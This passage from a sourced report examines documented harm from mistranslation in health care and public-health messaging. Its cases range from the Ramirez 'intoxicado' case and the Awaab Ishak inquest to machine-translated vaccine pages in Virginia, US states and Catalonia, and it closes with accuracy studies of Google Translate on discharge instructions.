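The settlement figure of $71 million is right, but Ramirez may not have received it all at once. Van Kempen (2007), in *Legal Risks of Ineffective Communication*, writes that it "topped $71 million", citing a 1984 article in the magazine *Medical Economics*. A *Palm Beach Post* headline from November 1983, listed in Clinical Monster's references, has "Up to $71 Million", which suggests a maximum, perhaps payable over many years. DeCamp gives $17 million, most likely because two digits were swapped.

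Translation software might well have made the same mistake. When DeCamp entered "intoxicado" into two translation systems in 2017, Google Translate and SYSTRAN both gave "intoxicated", and only Google Translate listed "poison" as a second choice. She also found many web pages that paired "intoxicado" with "intoxicated", so some Spanish speakers evidently use the word for the effects of drink or drugs. Software given a single word has no context for choosing between its meanings. An interpreter who was unsure could have asked the family what the patient had taken.

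In the other famous case, surgeons at a Berlin hospital gave 47 patients an artificial knee between May 2006 and March 2007 without cementing the upper part, which caps the thigh bone and was designed to be fixed with bone cement. The American manufacturer sold two versions, and the English label on this one read "non-modular cemented". Fakler, Robinson and colleagues (2007) explain in *Errors in handling and manufacturing of orthopaedic implants* that the hospital's staff translated this as "non-cemented" or "without cement", applying the "non" to "cemented" instead of "modular". Google Translate made a similar mistake with a negation in the Romanian depression leaflet, which ended up saying that people who could not eat also could not lose weight.

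By the time Fakler and colleagues wrote, 30 of the 47 patients had had a second operation, four were waiting for one, and the other 13 had reported no complaints. The figure of 47 is the number of wrongly fitted implants, though some retellings describe all 47 patients as injured.

Several other checks also failed. The box contained instructions in German. The cemented version has a smooth surface and the uncemented version a porous one, but neither the surgeons nor the staff handing them the parts noticed the difference. The hospital's spokesperson said the parts had been put on the wrong shelf even though a manufacturer's representative was supervising. Staff realised the mistake only when the manufacturer added a German sticker reading "without cement" to boxes of the uncemented version. Fakler and colleagues, who worked at another Berlin hospital, took most of these facts from newspaper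 reports, and the manufacturer did not comment on its representative's role.

### Pharmacy labels in the Bronx

For *Accuracy of computer-generated, Spanish-language medicine labels*, Sharif and Tse (2010) surveyed 286 pharmacies in the Bronx, a part of New York City where 44% of people speak Spanish. About three-quarters of the pharmacies provided labels in Spanish. Fox News' *Drug label accuracy getting lost in translation* reports that nearly 90% of these used a computer program to translate the labels and 3% used professional interpreters. Sharif and Tse then generated 76 labels with 13 of the 14 programs the pharmacists had named, and found serious errors in half of the labels.

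Many labels mixed English and Spanish because the programs had translated only some of the words. Fierce Healthcare's *Up to half of Spanish-translated prescriptions include dangerous mistakes* gives the best-known example. "Once" means eleven in Spanish, so if a program translates the rest of "take one tablet once a day" but leaves "once" as it is, a Spanish speaker can read the label as an instruction to take eleven a day. Readers can recognize most leftover English words as foreign and ask a pharmacist about them, but "once" looks like Spanish and appears where a number should be.

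An earlier survey of all 161 pharmacies then in the Bronx found the same weakness. According to PSNet, the US government's patient safety website, 31% could not print labels in Spanish at all. One chain's program could not translate "dropperful" or "for thirty days". Instructions on medicine labels use a small set of phrases, so a pharmacist could have had a professional translate each one once and stored the translations. Interviewed for HealthDay's *Prescriptions Translated to Spanish Could Be Hazardous to Health* (2010), Sharif called the available technology "inadequate".

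The researchers made the 76 labels for the study, and no patient took medicine according to them, so the study found potentially harmful errors but did not observe injuries. Half of the Spanish labels handed out in the Bronx may not have been wrong, since some programs were presumably used much more than others. The study also came six years before Google Translate moved to neural networks. A modern system would rarely leave "once" in English and would be more likely to produce a complete, fluent label with a less visible mistake.

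### A death after staff used a translation app

Awaab Ishak, a two-year-old from Rochdale in northern England, died on 21 December 2020. His family's flat was full of mould, which had caused severe inflammation and swelling in his airways. On 19 December his parents took him to an urgent care centre in Rochdale because he was struggling to breathe, and it sent him to the Royal Oldham Hospital. Covid rules allowed only one parent to stay, so his mother, Aisha Amin, stayed with him. She spoke very little English.

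A doctor diagnosed croup, and Awaab improved enough to go home on 20 December. The doctor told the inquest that she had used Google Translate to tell his mother he should "go to hospital" if he had trouble breathing again. Both ITV News' *Mother pleaded for help with mouldy flat before toddler Awaab Ishak dies* (2022) and Garden Court North Chambers' *Awaab Ishak Inquest* report that the doctor used Google Translate instead of a telephone interpreting service and did not specify the Royal Oldham.

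Awaab got worse the next day. His father, who speaks some English, rang the children's community nursing team, which told him he could take the boy to hospital himself. The parents went back to the urgent care centre in Rochdale. Awaab stopped breathing there, and his heart stopped on the way to Oldham. A doctor testified that he would not have died if his parents had called an ambulance or taken him straight to the Royal Oldham Hospital, where staff could have placed a breathing tube beyond the blockage. According to The Justice Gap, a legal magazine, the NHS trust that ran both sites accepted that, on balance, he would not have died when he did if he had reached the Royal Oldham sooner.

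In *Inquest Touching the Death of Awaab Ishak*, the coroner, Kearsley, found that Awaab's illness was entirely due to the mould. She also found that the advice given to his parents had led to poorer treatment in his last hours, and that the hospital should have given them clear instructions at discharge "using an appropriate translator". She did not consider these failures serious enough to count as neglect. Her ruling does not mention Google Translate, and she did not find that the advice was mistranslated.

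The Arabic may well have been perfect. "Go to hospital" is easy to translate, but the English was too vague. A telephone interpreter would have passed on the same vague sentence, but his mother could have asked which hospital, and the interpreter might have noticed that she was unsure. The case is therefore evidence against using an app in place of an interpreter, but only weak evidence about the quality of machine translation. The nursing team's advice to the father was also inadequate, but the ruling does not connect that call with an app.

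Taylor-Stilgoe, do Carmo and Braun (2024) use Awaab's death as a leading example in a magazine article on the risks of automated translation in health care. They call the instructions "insufficiently precise", not mistranslated. They also note that when nothing more could be done for Awaab, the medical team did get an Arabic-speaking doctor to explain this to his parents.

Official findings that a software mistranslation injured a particular patient are hard to find for the years from 2020 to 2026, although professional interpreters have every reason to publicise such a case. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026) introduces its collection of real incidents with a man arrested over a mistranslated greeting, police searches and investigations that went wrong, and a broadcaster that had to drop its AI translations. For health care, the introduction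 instead cites research on plausible but wrong translations. A hospital or an insurer may well have an unpublished case, so the lack of a well-known one does not mean that no patient has been hurt.

### No translation at all

Other inquests have dealt with help that staff never arranged. A 2025 inquest in Cornwall concerned a baby called Izzah. Health staff knew that she was bottle-fed, which the coroner observed could have meant formula or expressed breast milk, but none of them had found out that she was being given cow's milk. According to the Professional Interpreters Alliance (2025), her parents had received the council's guide to feeding a baby, which was available only in English and did not explain the risks of cow's milk. Nobody gave them the UNICEF version, which explained those risks and was available in Urdu.

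The council's guide did not include the warning, so even a flawless translation, by a person or a machine, would not have given it to the parents. They needed the other guide, or a conversation in which someone asked what was in the bottle. Her father spoke what the coroner called "excellent English", but it was not his first language, and the coroner said an interpreter should have been present whenever the family dealt with health staff.

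English coroners must write to an organisation when an inquest reveals a risk of further deaths. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Vilem Bock Prevention of future deaths report* (2022) is one such letter. It concerns a man who died at Tameside General Hospital, near Manchester, in June 2021, after a collection of blood near his rectum became infected and caused sepsis. The coroner noted that the hospital trust had since become better at identifying patients who need an interpreter. The trust had evidently been worse at this before, but the improvement does not show how much that contributed to the man's death.

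Van Kempen describes two older American cases. In one, Gricelda, a 13-year-old in the Phoenix area, usually interpreted for her Spanish-speaking parents, but she was in too much pain to explain her own symptoms. Emergency room staff gave her a pregnancy test, diagnosed an inflamed stomach and sent her home. A second doctor saw her the next day, with a 14-year-old friend interpreting, and did not treat her either. When the family went back to the hospital, staff discovered that her appendix had burst, and she died a few hours later.

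Rita Quintero's case shows that staff can also arrange help in the wrong language. She was found on the streets of a Kansas town, oddly dressed and able to say only a few words of Spanish. Doctors decided she was mentally ill and kept her in hospital for 12 years on psychiatric drugs. They occasionally brought in Spanish interpreters, but she was a Tarahumara from Mexico who spoke Ramuri. A translation app set to Spanish would have helped her no more than the interpreters did. The behaviour the doctors took for illness came partly from her culture and partly from the drugs. A court later allowed her to sue, on the ground that nobody can give informed consent to treatment explained in a language they do not understand.

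### The malpractice review

The closest thing to a count of such injuries is *The High Costs of Language Barriers in Medical Malpractice*, a 2010 review by the National Health Law Program and the public health school at the University of California, Berkeley. Gonzales's *Medical interpreters in short supply as health coverage grows* reports that the researchers examined 1,373 malpractice claims and linked 35 of them, or about 2.5%, to inadequate interpreting. The claims came from four states between 2005 and 2009, according to *It's a Matter of Interpretation*, an article by the law firm Nelson Hardiman. Five of the patients died, and others had amputations or organ damage.

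According to a summary by GLOBO, an interpreting company, the patient had no competent interpreter in 32 of the 35 cases (91%), and the provider had not translated important documents in 12. Since these counts add up to 44, at least nine cases involved both failures. *Adequate translation services crucial; here's why*, in Urology Times, reports that the insurer paid $2.3 million in compensation and $2.8 million for lawyers.

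An emergency department mistook a nine-year-old Vietnamese girl's sepsis for a stomach infection. According to Clinical Monster, her 16-year-old brother interpreted for her and her parents. The doctor prescribed Reglan, an anti-nausea drug, and she died of a severe reaction to it. He admitted that he had not told her parents that the drug was not recommended for children. A professional interpreter might have helped him reach the right diagnosis, but could not have conveyed the warning because he never gave it. The case settled for $200,000.

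The 2.5% is a share of one insurer's claims, not of patients or visits, and it depends on the reviewers' judgement of what went wrong in each case. Most of the failures they counted involved missing or unqualified interpreters, in years when few doctors had a translation app on their phones. The review is good evidence that patients come to harm without a competent interpreter. Articles about translation apps sometimes quote it, but it contains almost no information about machine translation.

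Little of the more recent insurance data is public. *The Role of Language Barriers in Medical Liability Claims*, a 2026 notice from the New York insurer MLMIC, reports that claims involving a language barrier end in a payment more often than other claims do. This could mean that the care was worse, or that hospitals find it hard to defend themselves when their notes don't show that the patient understood.

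### Why such harm is under-recorded

Hospitals in Pennsylvania report safety incidents to the state. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory counted 232 events involving a language barrier between June 2004 and May 2010, or about 39 a year in a state of more than 12 million people. The true number is almost certainly much higher, because staff had to recognise that language was part of the problem and then choose to report it.

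Patients often cannot identify a translation error as the cause of harm. In the invented example of the blood pressure tablets, a patient who faints during the scan will blame the tablets or her heart, not the translation. The nurse, who knows what the English message said, will probably write in the chart that the patient did not follow instructions. Both explanations would be reasonable given what the patient and the nurse know.

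In 2004, a Korean man went to a hospital in Queens, New York, with a head injury from playing football. Children, neighbours and relatives interpreted for him, according to Clinical Monster, which cites a *New York Times* report from that July. The hospital's own interpreter came only on the day he went home, to tell the family that he was being discharged and should take some Tylenol, a painkiller. The hospital had booked follow-up appointments, but the family did not go because they could not afford them and did not realise how serious the injury was. An appointment system would have recorded only that he did not attend. He died about a month later. The family learned only after his death what had been wrong with him and that he could have applied for emergency Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

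A doctor interviewed for *Impacts of language barriers on healthcare access and quality*, a study of Afaan Oromoo speakers in Ethiopia's capital, remembered a girl who went home after lung surgery with a tube in her chest. An untrained interpreter had told the family when to return to have it removed, and the staff believed the family had understood. The family returned three months later, long after the appointment, with the girl in critical condition and needing a second operation. In this case, someone worked out why the family was late and blamed the staff for not informing them properly.

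Lawsuits also miss many cases. Van Kempen points out that people who struggle with a health system because of their language usually struggle with the courts for the same reason. *Medical Interpreting Services for Refugees in Canada* says that patients whose right to stay in a country is uncertain are less likely to make a claim. The people most exposed to bad translations are therefore among the least likely to appear in a review of malpractice claims.

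Machine translation makes the evidence even harder to recover, because a phrase typed into a phone may disappear when the screen is cleared. The doctor disclosed the use of Google Translate while giving evidence at the Ishak inquest, almost two years after the conversation. The police cases that rpstranslations describes left a better record. In 2017 a Kansas state trooper used Google Translate to ask a driver whether he could search the car, but the Spanish was closer to "Can I find the car?" The driver faced drug charges, so what he had agreed to was disputed. Professional interpreters examined the exchange, and in 2018 a federal court threw out the evidence from the search. Patients sent home with mistranslated instructions seldom have anyone to check the translation.

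An injury is recorded as a translation error only if the patient returns, someone asks what the instructions were, the translated text is still available, and someone who reads both languages compares it with the original. If each of these happened one time in five, a figure chosen only for illustration, one injury in 625 would be recorded. The chance is probably even lower for a public web page. Someone who delayed a vaccination because of a bad translation, such as the one on Virginia's vaccine page, and then fell ill would look to hospital staff like any other unvaccinated patient.

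## Vaccine and pandemic information on official websites

The public can check machine translation more easily on official websites than in hospitals, because anyone can open a page, choose a language and compare the translation with the original. A student or reporter can therefore find an error before any reader complains. Many health departments use a Google Translate menu, a plug-in (or widget) that translates pages on demand. Nobody at the department sees the translation before the reader does, and it can change whenever Google updates its system.

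### "Not required" and "not necessary" in Virginia

In January 2021, the Virginia Department of Health stated in English on its frequently asked questions page that the COVID-19 vaccine was not required, meaning that the state would not force anyone to have it. Readers who chose Spanish from the Google Translate menu saw "la vacuna no es necesaria", or "the vaccine is not necessary". The department relied on Google Translate for more than 90 languages, according to WRIC, a television station in Richmond.

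Students at George Mason University noticed the error. The American Translators Association reports that the students told their teacher, Rebecca Vargas-Jackson, who sat on the state's vaccination advisory group, and that the group raised it at a meeting. *The Virginian-Pilot* published the story on 11 January. Medscape's *Lost in Translation* (2021) describes the correction as quick, while Graham writes in *Carroll Foy announces proposals for stronger communication with Latinx community* that the mistake was on the page for nearly a month. Both accounts can be true if weeks passed before anyone alerted the department.

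According to the replacement Spanish text, the vaccine "no será obligatoria" (will not be mandatory), there are no legal penalties for refusing it, and the department recommends getting it once it is available. The added recommendation probably helps as much as the better adjective, because someone who misunderstands the first half of the sentence still learns that the department recommends the vaccine.

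The department never conceded that the first version was wrong. Its communications director, Maria Reppas, told WRIC that many Spanish speakers read it as intended, to mean that nobody would force the vaccine on them. That reading is plausible because "you don't need to" can mean "you don't have to" in Spanish as well as in English, and the English word "required" is ambiguous too. But a reader who already doubted the vaccine could easily take the sentence as official support for those doubts. If the English had used "mandatory", Google Translate would probably have chosen "obligatoria".

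The effect of the Spanish mistranslation on vaccination is unknown. Bell notes in *Google Translate Causes Vaccine Mishap* that by 13 January Latinos had received only 9% of Virginia's vaccine doses, although they made up 21% of its COVID-19 hospitalisations. That gap is a reason to worry about bad Spanish, but it does not measure the harm done by the mistranslation. Vaccine was scarce that month and went mainly to health workers and nursing-home residents, so most readers of the page could not have had a dose anyway. Some may have remembered the message and turned the vaccine down in the spring. Measuring the effect would have required comparing people who read the Spanish page with similar people who read a correct one, and nobody seems to have done so.

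Sabrina Moreno, a newspaper reporter cited by Bell, found that besides Google Translate, the department's main sources of translations were three marketing agencies, none of which listed translation among its services. A month later the state opened a vaccine registration site, and Graham, in *VDH caught using Google Translate for Spanish version of COVID-19 page again*, reports that its Spanish version also came from Google Translate. Mel Leonor, a reporter whose first language is Spanish, called it "workable but not adequate". She pointed to the box for a first name, which was labelled "Nombre de pila", a correct but rather formal term for a given name. The registration page may therefore have been a good deal better than the vaccine page, but the state had promised a Spanish version and supplied one that apparently no Spanish speaker had edited.

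### How many US vaccine sites used machine translation

Virginia was not unusual in relying on software. In *Analysis of Language Translations of State Governments' Coronavirus Disease 2019 Vaccine Websites*, Tensmeyer, Dinh and colleagues (2022) examined the sites of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and the federal government between 12 and 19 October 2021. Two reviewers independently searched each site for translated information on whether the vaccines were safe and effective and on how to get vaccinated.

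| Translation offered | Safety and effectiveness | How to get the vaccine |
|--|--|--|
| Professional, in at least one language | 29 sites (56%) | 27 sites (52%) |
| Machine translation only | 19 sites (37%) | 17 sites (33%) |
| None | 4 sites (8%) | 8 sites (15%) |

A site needed professional translation into only one language to count in the top row, and the translation only had to contain the basic facts, not everything in the English. Machine translation that a professional had reviewed also counted as professional. Thirteen of the 29 sites with professional safety information offered raw machine translation in other languages, so a Spanish speaker and a Korean speaker could get text of very different reliability from the same site. Together with the 19 sites that had only machine translation, that makes 32 sites, or more than three in five, where some readers got unchecked safety information.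 By then Virginia was one of the 13, with professional translations of both kinds of information but some safety pages still translated by software.

The researchers asked health departments how they produced their translations. For the nine that did not answer, the researchers looked for clues such as non-English text in a page's source code or images whose text changed with the language. They think they may have mistaken some machine translations for professional ones, which would make the true share of professional translation even lower.

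About 66 million people in the states and the District of Columbia spoke a language other than English at home. Tensmeyer and colleagues calculated that 26 million of them had no professional translation of the safety information in their language on their state's site, and 29 million had no professional translation of the instructions for getting vaccinated. The researchers acknowledge that these totals overstate the need, because many of these people also read English well. The researchers cite an older census estimate of 25 million Americans with limited English proficiency, about 38% of the 66 million. At that rate, the totals would fall to about 10 million and 11 million, though the real share varies by language.

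The number of sites with enough translations depends on the standard. The most common state policy requires a translation only for languages that at least 5% of residents speak. By that rule, 24 of the 52 sites needed no translation and the other 28 needed only Spanish, and 44 of the 52 passed for safety information. With a threshold of 0.5%, only 20 passed. The researchers derived the strictest threshold, 0.07%, from laws in Hawaii and the District of Columbia. Only Washington State met it, with translations into 34 languages. The federal site offered translations only in Spanish.

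The number of languages needed is another reason health departments like widgets. At the strictest threshold, New York and Maryland would each need information in 35 languages and would have to revise every version whenever the advice changed. A widget translates each update immediately and for free. But the smallest language communities are the least likely to get a professional translation, and many of them speak low-resource languages, for which machine translation tends to be worst.

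Tensmeyer and colleagues did not assess translation quality, so their audit shows how many sites exposed readers to unchecked text, not how many contained an error like Virginia's. Some complaints from the same year were more specific. Public Health Post's *Vaccinations Lost in Translation* describes one that the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, made to the federal health department in April 2021. The complaint alleged that translations from the city and county of Los Angeles were up to 50% inaccurate, a figure that is hard to interpret without knowing how the group measured it. On the Massachusetts site, a faulty link sent visitors who selected Spanish to a scheduling page in English, a problem that better translation software would not have fixed.

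### "Record doses" and other errors in Catalonia

The Catalan government's health service writes its website in Catalan and provides Spanish, English and French through a Google Translate widget. Pym, Ayvazyan and Prioleau (2022), in *Should raw machine translation be used for public-health information?*, studied the site's COVID-19 vaccination pages in 2021 and 2022, concentrating on the English. Prioleau, who was then interpreting at an American clinic that gave the vaccines, also post-edited the site so that they could compare the raw output with a corrected version.

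Pym and colleagues found the translations "surprisingly readable" and judged that readers could correctly understand almost all the basic information. The errors in this table are exceptions that they chose as illustrations, and they did not count how often such errors occurred.

| Meaning of the Catalan | Google Translate's English | Likely effect on a reader |
|--|--|--|
| Booster dose | "record dose", sometimes "memory dose" | Does not recognise the booster |
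| If you are in quarantine | "If you are in your forties" | Confusion, perhaps amusement |
| Deal with the health system remotely | "Make arrangements in person" | Could go to a clinic unnecessarily |
| A child with COVID-19 cannot have the vaccine | "you cannot be vaccinated" | A parent could put off their own dose |
| Find out how to get your second dose | "find out how the second dose is called" | Does not learn how to get it |
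| Hand gel dispensers | "Hydroalcoholic ice dispensers" | Probably guesses the meaning |
| Health A–Z | "Hi AZ" | Ignores it |

The third error is the most serious because the English is clear and sounds like normal advice. The Catalan phrase "no presencial" means "not in person", and both the English and French versions dropped the "no". As with "non-weight bearing" in the hospital sentences, the negation was attached to a description rather than to the verb. During a pandemic, the mistranslated advice would bring people into waiting rooms that the health service was trying to keep empty. Pym and colleagues do not report anyone who went to a clinic because of it.

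The error about children comes from a difference in grammar. Catalan can leave out the subject of a verb, so the original can say "cannot be vaccinated" about a child with COVID-19 without saying who. English needs a subject, and Google Translate supplied "you" instead of "they". The French version was correct.

"Record dose" is unlikely to make anyone do something dangerous, but someone who has heard about boosters on the news and searches the page for "booster" will find nothing. The problem was worse in a 2022 announcement on the site of who could now have a booster, because the word appeared only inside a picture. Google Translate does not normally translate text in pictures, so the English text below the picture announced that something was open to a new group without naming the booster.

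Pym and colleagues searched for "hydroalcoholic ice dispensers" in July 2022 and found the phrase on the sites of 67 hotels and public institutions. They suggest that these had copied the official wording, but many could equally have made the same mistake independently by putting the same words through the same software. By then the health service had replaced the Catalan "gel", which can mean either gel or ice, with a word for "solutions" or "preparations", and the mistranslation had disappeared from its own site.

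Another sentence shows how unstable a widget's output can be. The Catalan says, in a convoluted way, that nobody with COVID-19 or in quarantine, including children, can have the vaccine. The article quotes one English version that begins "Not all people, including children, can be vaccinated", which implies that some people with COVID-19 can. A few pages later it quotes another version, clumsy but correct, in which none of them can. Google Translate's output had presumably changed between the two checks, so two people who read the page in different months could have received different advice even though the Catalan had not changed.

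The site's disclaimer was also mistranslated. The Catalan text says that Google Translate produces the versions in languages other than Catalan, but the English text refers to "the Catalan language versions of this website". The warning that the translation may contain errors therefore seemed to apply to the one version that people had written. Pym and colleagues doubt that such a disclaimer would protect the health service in court.

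The site also had professional translations, but these could be out of date. After several clicks, the researchers found a vaccination guide in good English with the right medical terms. It dated from October 2021, and in June 2022 it still did not mention boosters. People who read the bad machine translation at least had a chance of learning that there was another dose to get. When advice changes every few weeks, a slightly garbled but current page may well be more useful than a well-written one that is months out of date.

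In a leaflet for refugees from Ukraine, the Catalan text literally offered a booster to people who had already received it, and the English version repeated the contradiction. The human translator who wrote the Ukrainian version understood what the writer must have meant and offered the booster to people "already vaccinated". Pym and colleagues would still allow machine translation on such sites, but they recommend post-editing, medical glossaries and, above all, clearer Catalan. They tried out clearer Catalan by rewriting several of the sentences above.

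The number of people who depended on the English and French pages is uncertain. In a 2018 survey, only 0.2% of the Catalan population, or 15,507 people, said they understood neither Catalan nor Spanish. However, the survey asked about everyday conversation, and medical advice is harder to understand. Pym and colleagues also point out that the Catalan courts provided interpreting 30,270 times in 2021, nearly twice the survey's figure, but one defendant can need an interpreter at several hearings, which weakens the comparison.

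### Readers' trust in an official translation

Pym and colleagues tested a few of their examples on 19 readers, tracking their eye movements and asking what they understood and whether they trusted what they read. They report no scores, only remarks from follow-up interviews with exchange students. A German-speaking student was not much bothered by the contradictions and planned to clear them up with friends. A Japanese-speaking student assumed that her own English was at fault, explaining, "I trust it because it is from the government."

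Her answer is worrying because she noticed the odd sentence but blamed herself, having decided that a government would not publish a mistake. Two students are too few to show how common either reaction is, and the researchers describe this group as unusually good at working around errors. Of the 46 public health studies that Herrera-Espejel and Rach reviewed, 34 were technical assessments of the software and only 12 explored users' attitudes, mostly those of health staff. They concluded that research was lacking on whether people receive machine-translated texts differently from other texts.

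In Australia, errors in official translations led to ridicule and anger. On 28 July 2020, the federal government posted a tweet intended to direct Chinese speakers to more information about the pandemic. According to Giles, the opposition spokesperson on multicultural affairs, the Chinese meant "Use your language supplied information". In August, the national broadcaster ABC reported that community members found this and other official translations "nonsensical" and "laughable".

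The Department of Home Affairs explained the cause in November, in answers to a senator's questions. According to The New Daily (2020), the department had used a paid Google Translate service for the menus and navigation tiles of its COVID-19 website, and the tweet contained a version of that automatic text. Certified translators had always written the fact sheets. A spokesperson told Gizmodo Australia that the department had used the software to launch the site quickly in April 2020, and that certified translators then reviewed the whole site, including the menus. The awkward wording evidently remained somewhere until July, when it appeared on Twitter.

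Giles said it "beggars belief" that the department had relied on Google Translate. Mohammad Al-Khafaji, head of the Federation of Ethnic Community Councils of Australia, said that using it on an official government site was never acceptable, and gave the hypothetical example of a small error turning "stay at home" into "do not stay at home". The known machine translation error was a meaningless link label, which could stop someone finding a fact sheet but could hardly mislead them about the virus. Both men were also concerned about trust, which even a harmless error can damage, because people who have laughed at a government's Chinese may ignore its next message.

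Some of the other mistakes may not have involved translation software. In August, The New Daily (2020) reported that a poster about wearing masks in the state of Victoria mixed Farsi and Arabic. The two languages share most of an alphabet, so a designer who reads neither could easily paste in the wrong paragraph even if both translations were correct. In *Points in response to ABC report 13/8/2020*, Professionals Australia, a union that represents translators and interpreters, attributes the examples in the press to poor typesetting as well as allegedly poor translation.

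By November, Al-Khafaji was satisfied with the checks the government had added. By then the department had spent more than $2 million on certified translators, who had translated 95 documents into as many as 63 languages since March. Pym and colleagues write that Australian governments then generally avoided machine translation in health messages, at about the time the Catalan health service was adopting it.

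### An offensive term that professional translators also used

An accurate and fluent translation can still insult the people it is for. *Lost in translation*, a commentary in BMJ Global Health (Sandhu, Kouvroukoglou and colleagues, 2022), describes an example from the preparation of information sheets for a research project on cleft palate. Google Translate rendered "cleft lip" in Spanish as "labio leporino", or harelip, an old term that many people with the condition find offensive. It also used the equivalent of "harelip" in Dutch, Greek and Polish, but not in French. A Spanish-speaking clinician who treats cleft lips spotted the problem and suggested "labio hendido" or "labio fisurado", depending on the country.

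The researchers then sent the sheets to an international translation agency, which also used "labio leporino". Software and human translators presumably both use the old term because it is still common in Spanish. The commentary's full title cautions against commercial translation services as well as Google Translate, and the commentary is not about COVID-19. Sandhu and colleagues recommend that a native speaker who knows the clinical field check every medical translation, whoever produced it. They also want medical societies to publish lists of current and outdated terms in several languages.

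Their evidence on the general accuracy of machine translation is older than it appears. They write that serious errors remained "despite" Google's move to neural translation in 2016, and cite a test in which 42% of translated medical phrases were wrong. In the worst error, the Swahili translation of a message that a child was having a fit said that the child was dead. But the test dates from 2014, two years before the move, so it cannot show how much the move helped.

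### Plans for machine translation with human editors

California has tried to combine the speed of machine translation with the human check that Virginia's page lacked. *GenAI Solution for Language Access* (2024), an invitation to technology firms from the California Health and Human Services Agency (CalHHS), sets out a process in which generative AI produces a translation and qualified linguists then edit it. In 2024 CalHHS made parallel agreements to test this process with the translation company Smartling and the consulting firm Accenture.

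The agency's plans covered a broad range of documents and websites on health and social services. KFF Health News' *¿Cómo Se Dice?* reports that a spokesperson, asked which documents and languages the project would involve, said this was confidential. According to the article, a professional might need three hours to translate a 1,600-word document, while AI would take about a minute. The actual time saved would be smaller, because someone still has to post-edit the AI translation, and a careful editor has to read the English as well. Even so, the state might be able to afford translation into more than the five languages its policy required for vital documents (in 2023, Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog, Vietnamese and Korean).

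Translators and scholars told KFF Health News that the technology was not ready. Ching Wong, who has translated health material into Vietnamese and Chinese for 30 years, pointed out that the right Vietnamese word for "you" depends on the other person's standing in the family and community, so the wrong one can offend a patient. Rithy Lim, a Khmer interpreter, described a woman whose daughter translated her instructions for the night before surgery and turned "you cannot eat" into "you should not eat". The mother had breakfast, and the hospital had to reschedule the operation. One word made the difference, but a relative made the mistake, so the story is as much an argument for professional translation as against software.

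Sandra Hernández, who runs the California Health Care Foundation, supported the project on condition that people oversee the translations. Mark Ghaly, who then headed the state agency, promised, "We will not replace humans."

The project does not yet seem to be in routine use. An undated State of California page describes it as a test of whether AI can translate faster and more consistently, with human review and editing. The state's language policy, revised in October 2025 (CalHHS, 2025), still requires at least five languages for vital documents, including essential web pages. The California Department of Public Health was also still buying translation from outside. It issued a call for bids, *Centralized Language Translation Services* (2025), in November 2025 and announced its intended choice in January 2026. The winning firm may use machine translation itself.

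Hospitals and clinics in the state are running their own trials. *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (Haynes, 2026) includes Children's Hospital Los Angeles as a case study because it has tried to define which translations are critical. That is a sensible place to start, although the Virginia page shows how hard this can be. Its list of frequently asked questions looked like routine text, but one translated answer told people that they did not need a vaccine.

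Some official websites still offer raw machine translation. *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates New Laws Strengthening Protections for Patients and Providers* (2026), a late September press release from the California Attorney General's Office about reproductive and gender-affirming care, comes with a Google Translate menu and a notice that the office cannot guarantee the translation's accuracy.

Virginia has made more visible changes. Under the Virginia Department of Health's *Language and Disability Access Plan* for 2025 to 2027, Smartling translates the department's website into 11 languages. The department's language staff can now have bad translations corrected by reporting them to the state's technology agency, which was impossible with the old menu. They have also written a Spanish style guide for the contractor. The plan does not specify how much Smartling translates by machine. More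 than four years after the students found the error, the plan still lists guidelines for using machine translation and AI as a task to be done.

### Measles pages and their readers

Washington State had 45 confirmed measles cases in the first half of 2026, compared with six in all of 2024. The Washington State Department of Health's *Global to Local Measles Prevention Campaign Summary* (2026) describes a campaign in English, Marshallese, Somali, Spanish, Russian and Ukrainian, aimed at communities where few people had received the MMR vaccine. The department worked with 11 community organisations on the messages, which gave speakers of these languages a chance to object to bad wording before the public saw it. It also had its measles web pages translated into the 15 most-used languages in the state, though the summary does not describe the translation method.

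The department recorded fewer than five views of the Spanish, Russian and Ukrainian pages on most days in April 2026, and more than 150 on most days from 5 May to 15 June, during the campaign. In April, almost nobody would have seen a translation on these pages, whether or not it was accurate. In May, a mistake could have reached thousands of readers, many of whom had come because they had seen an advertisement or heard from a neighbour that they could trust the page.

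Audits like that of Tensmeyer and colleagues give a page the same mark whether five people read it or five thousand. Page views do not show how people use a page either, since a Ukrainian mother who reads it and books a vaccination for her son is counted the same way as one who closes it after the first line.

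## Accuracy tests on hospital instructions

Researchers have directly measured how often machine translations of hospital instructions are wrong, whereas audits of official websites only count the pages that carry unchecked machine translation. The researchers usually collect discharge instructions in English, remove the patients' names and put the text through one or more translation systems. Many also pay professionals to translate the same text. Raters who read both languages then compare each translation with the English and score it from 1 to 5 for adequacy, fluency, meaning (which covers connotation and intent as well as facts) and severity. A lower severity score means a more dangerous error.

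Ideally, raters do not know who or what produced a translation, because someone who expects a machine to do badly may look harder for its mistakes. This is hard to arrange because clumsy wording can reveal that a translation came from a machine. Reusing the same label for each system can also bias raters. Rao, McGee and Seideman labelled every ChatGPT translation "Engine 1" and every Google one "Engine 2" in *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate*, so a translator who disliked the first page from Engine 1 might have read its other pages more harshly.

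### Google Translate in 2019 and ChatGPT in 2023

*Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) tested Google Translate, soon after its move to neural networks, on 647 sentences from 100 emergency department instruction sheets. Translators put the Spanish and Chinese versions back into English. Two clinicians then judged each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. Google Translate got 92% of the sentences right in Spanish and 81% in Chinese. The clinicians considered 15 of the Spanish sentences (2%) and 50 of the Chinese ones (8%) potentially harmful.

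One of those sentences, a real instruction similar to the invented message about blood pressure tablets, told a patient to "hold the kidney medicine" until they had talked to their kidney doctor. The Spanish version said to keep the medicine and the Chinese version said to keep taking it. The clinicians rated both errors life-threatening.

Other errors began with typing mistakes. A clinician who meant "low back strain" wrote "low back stain", and Google Translate rendered this as a stain on the back. Spelling and grammar mistakes in the English multiplied the odds of an inaccurate translation by about 2.6 in both languages. Potential harm also varied by subject. In Chinese, 16% of the sentences about medication were potentially harmful, compared with 5% of those explaining a diagnosis or result. Khoong and colleagues deliberately included extra sheets with medication changes, so an ordinary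 batch might have produced somewhat better results.

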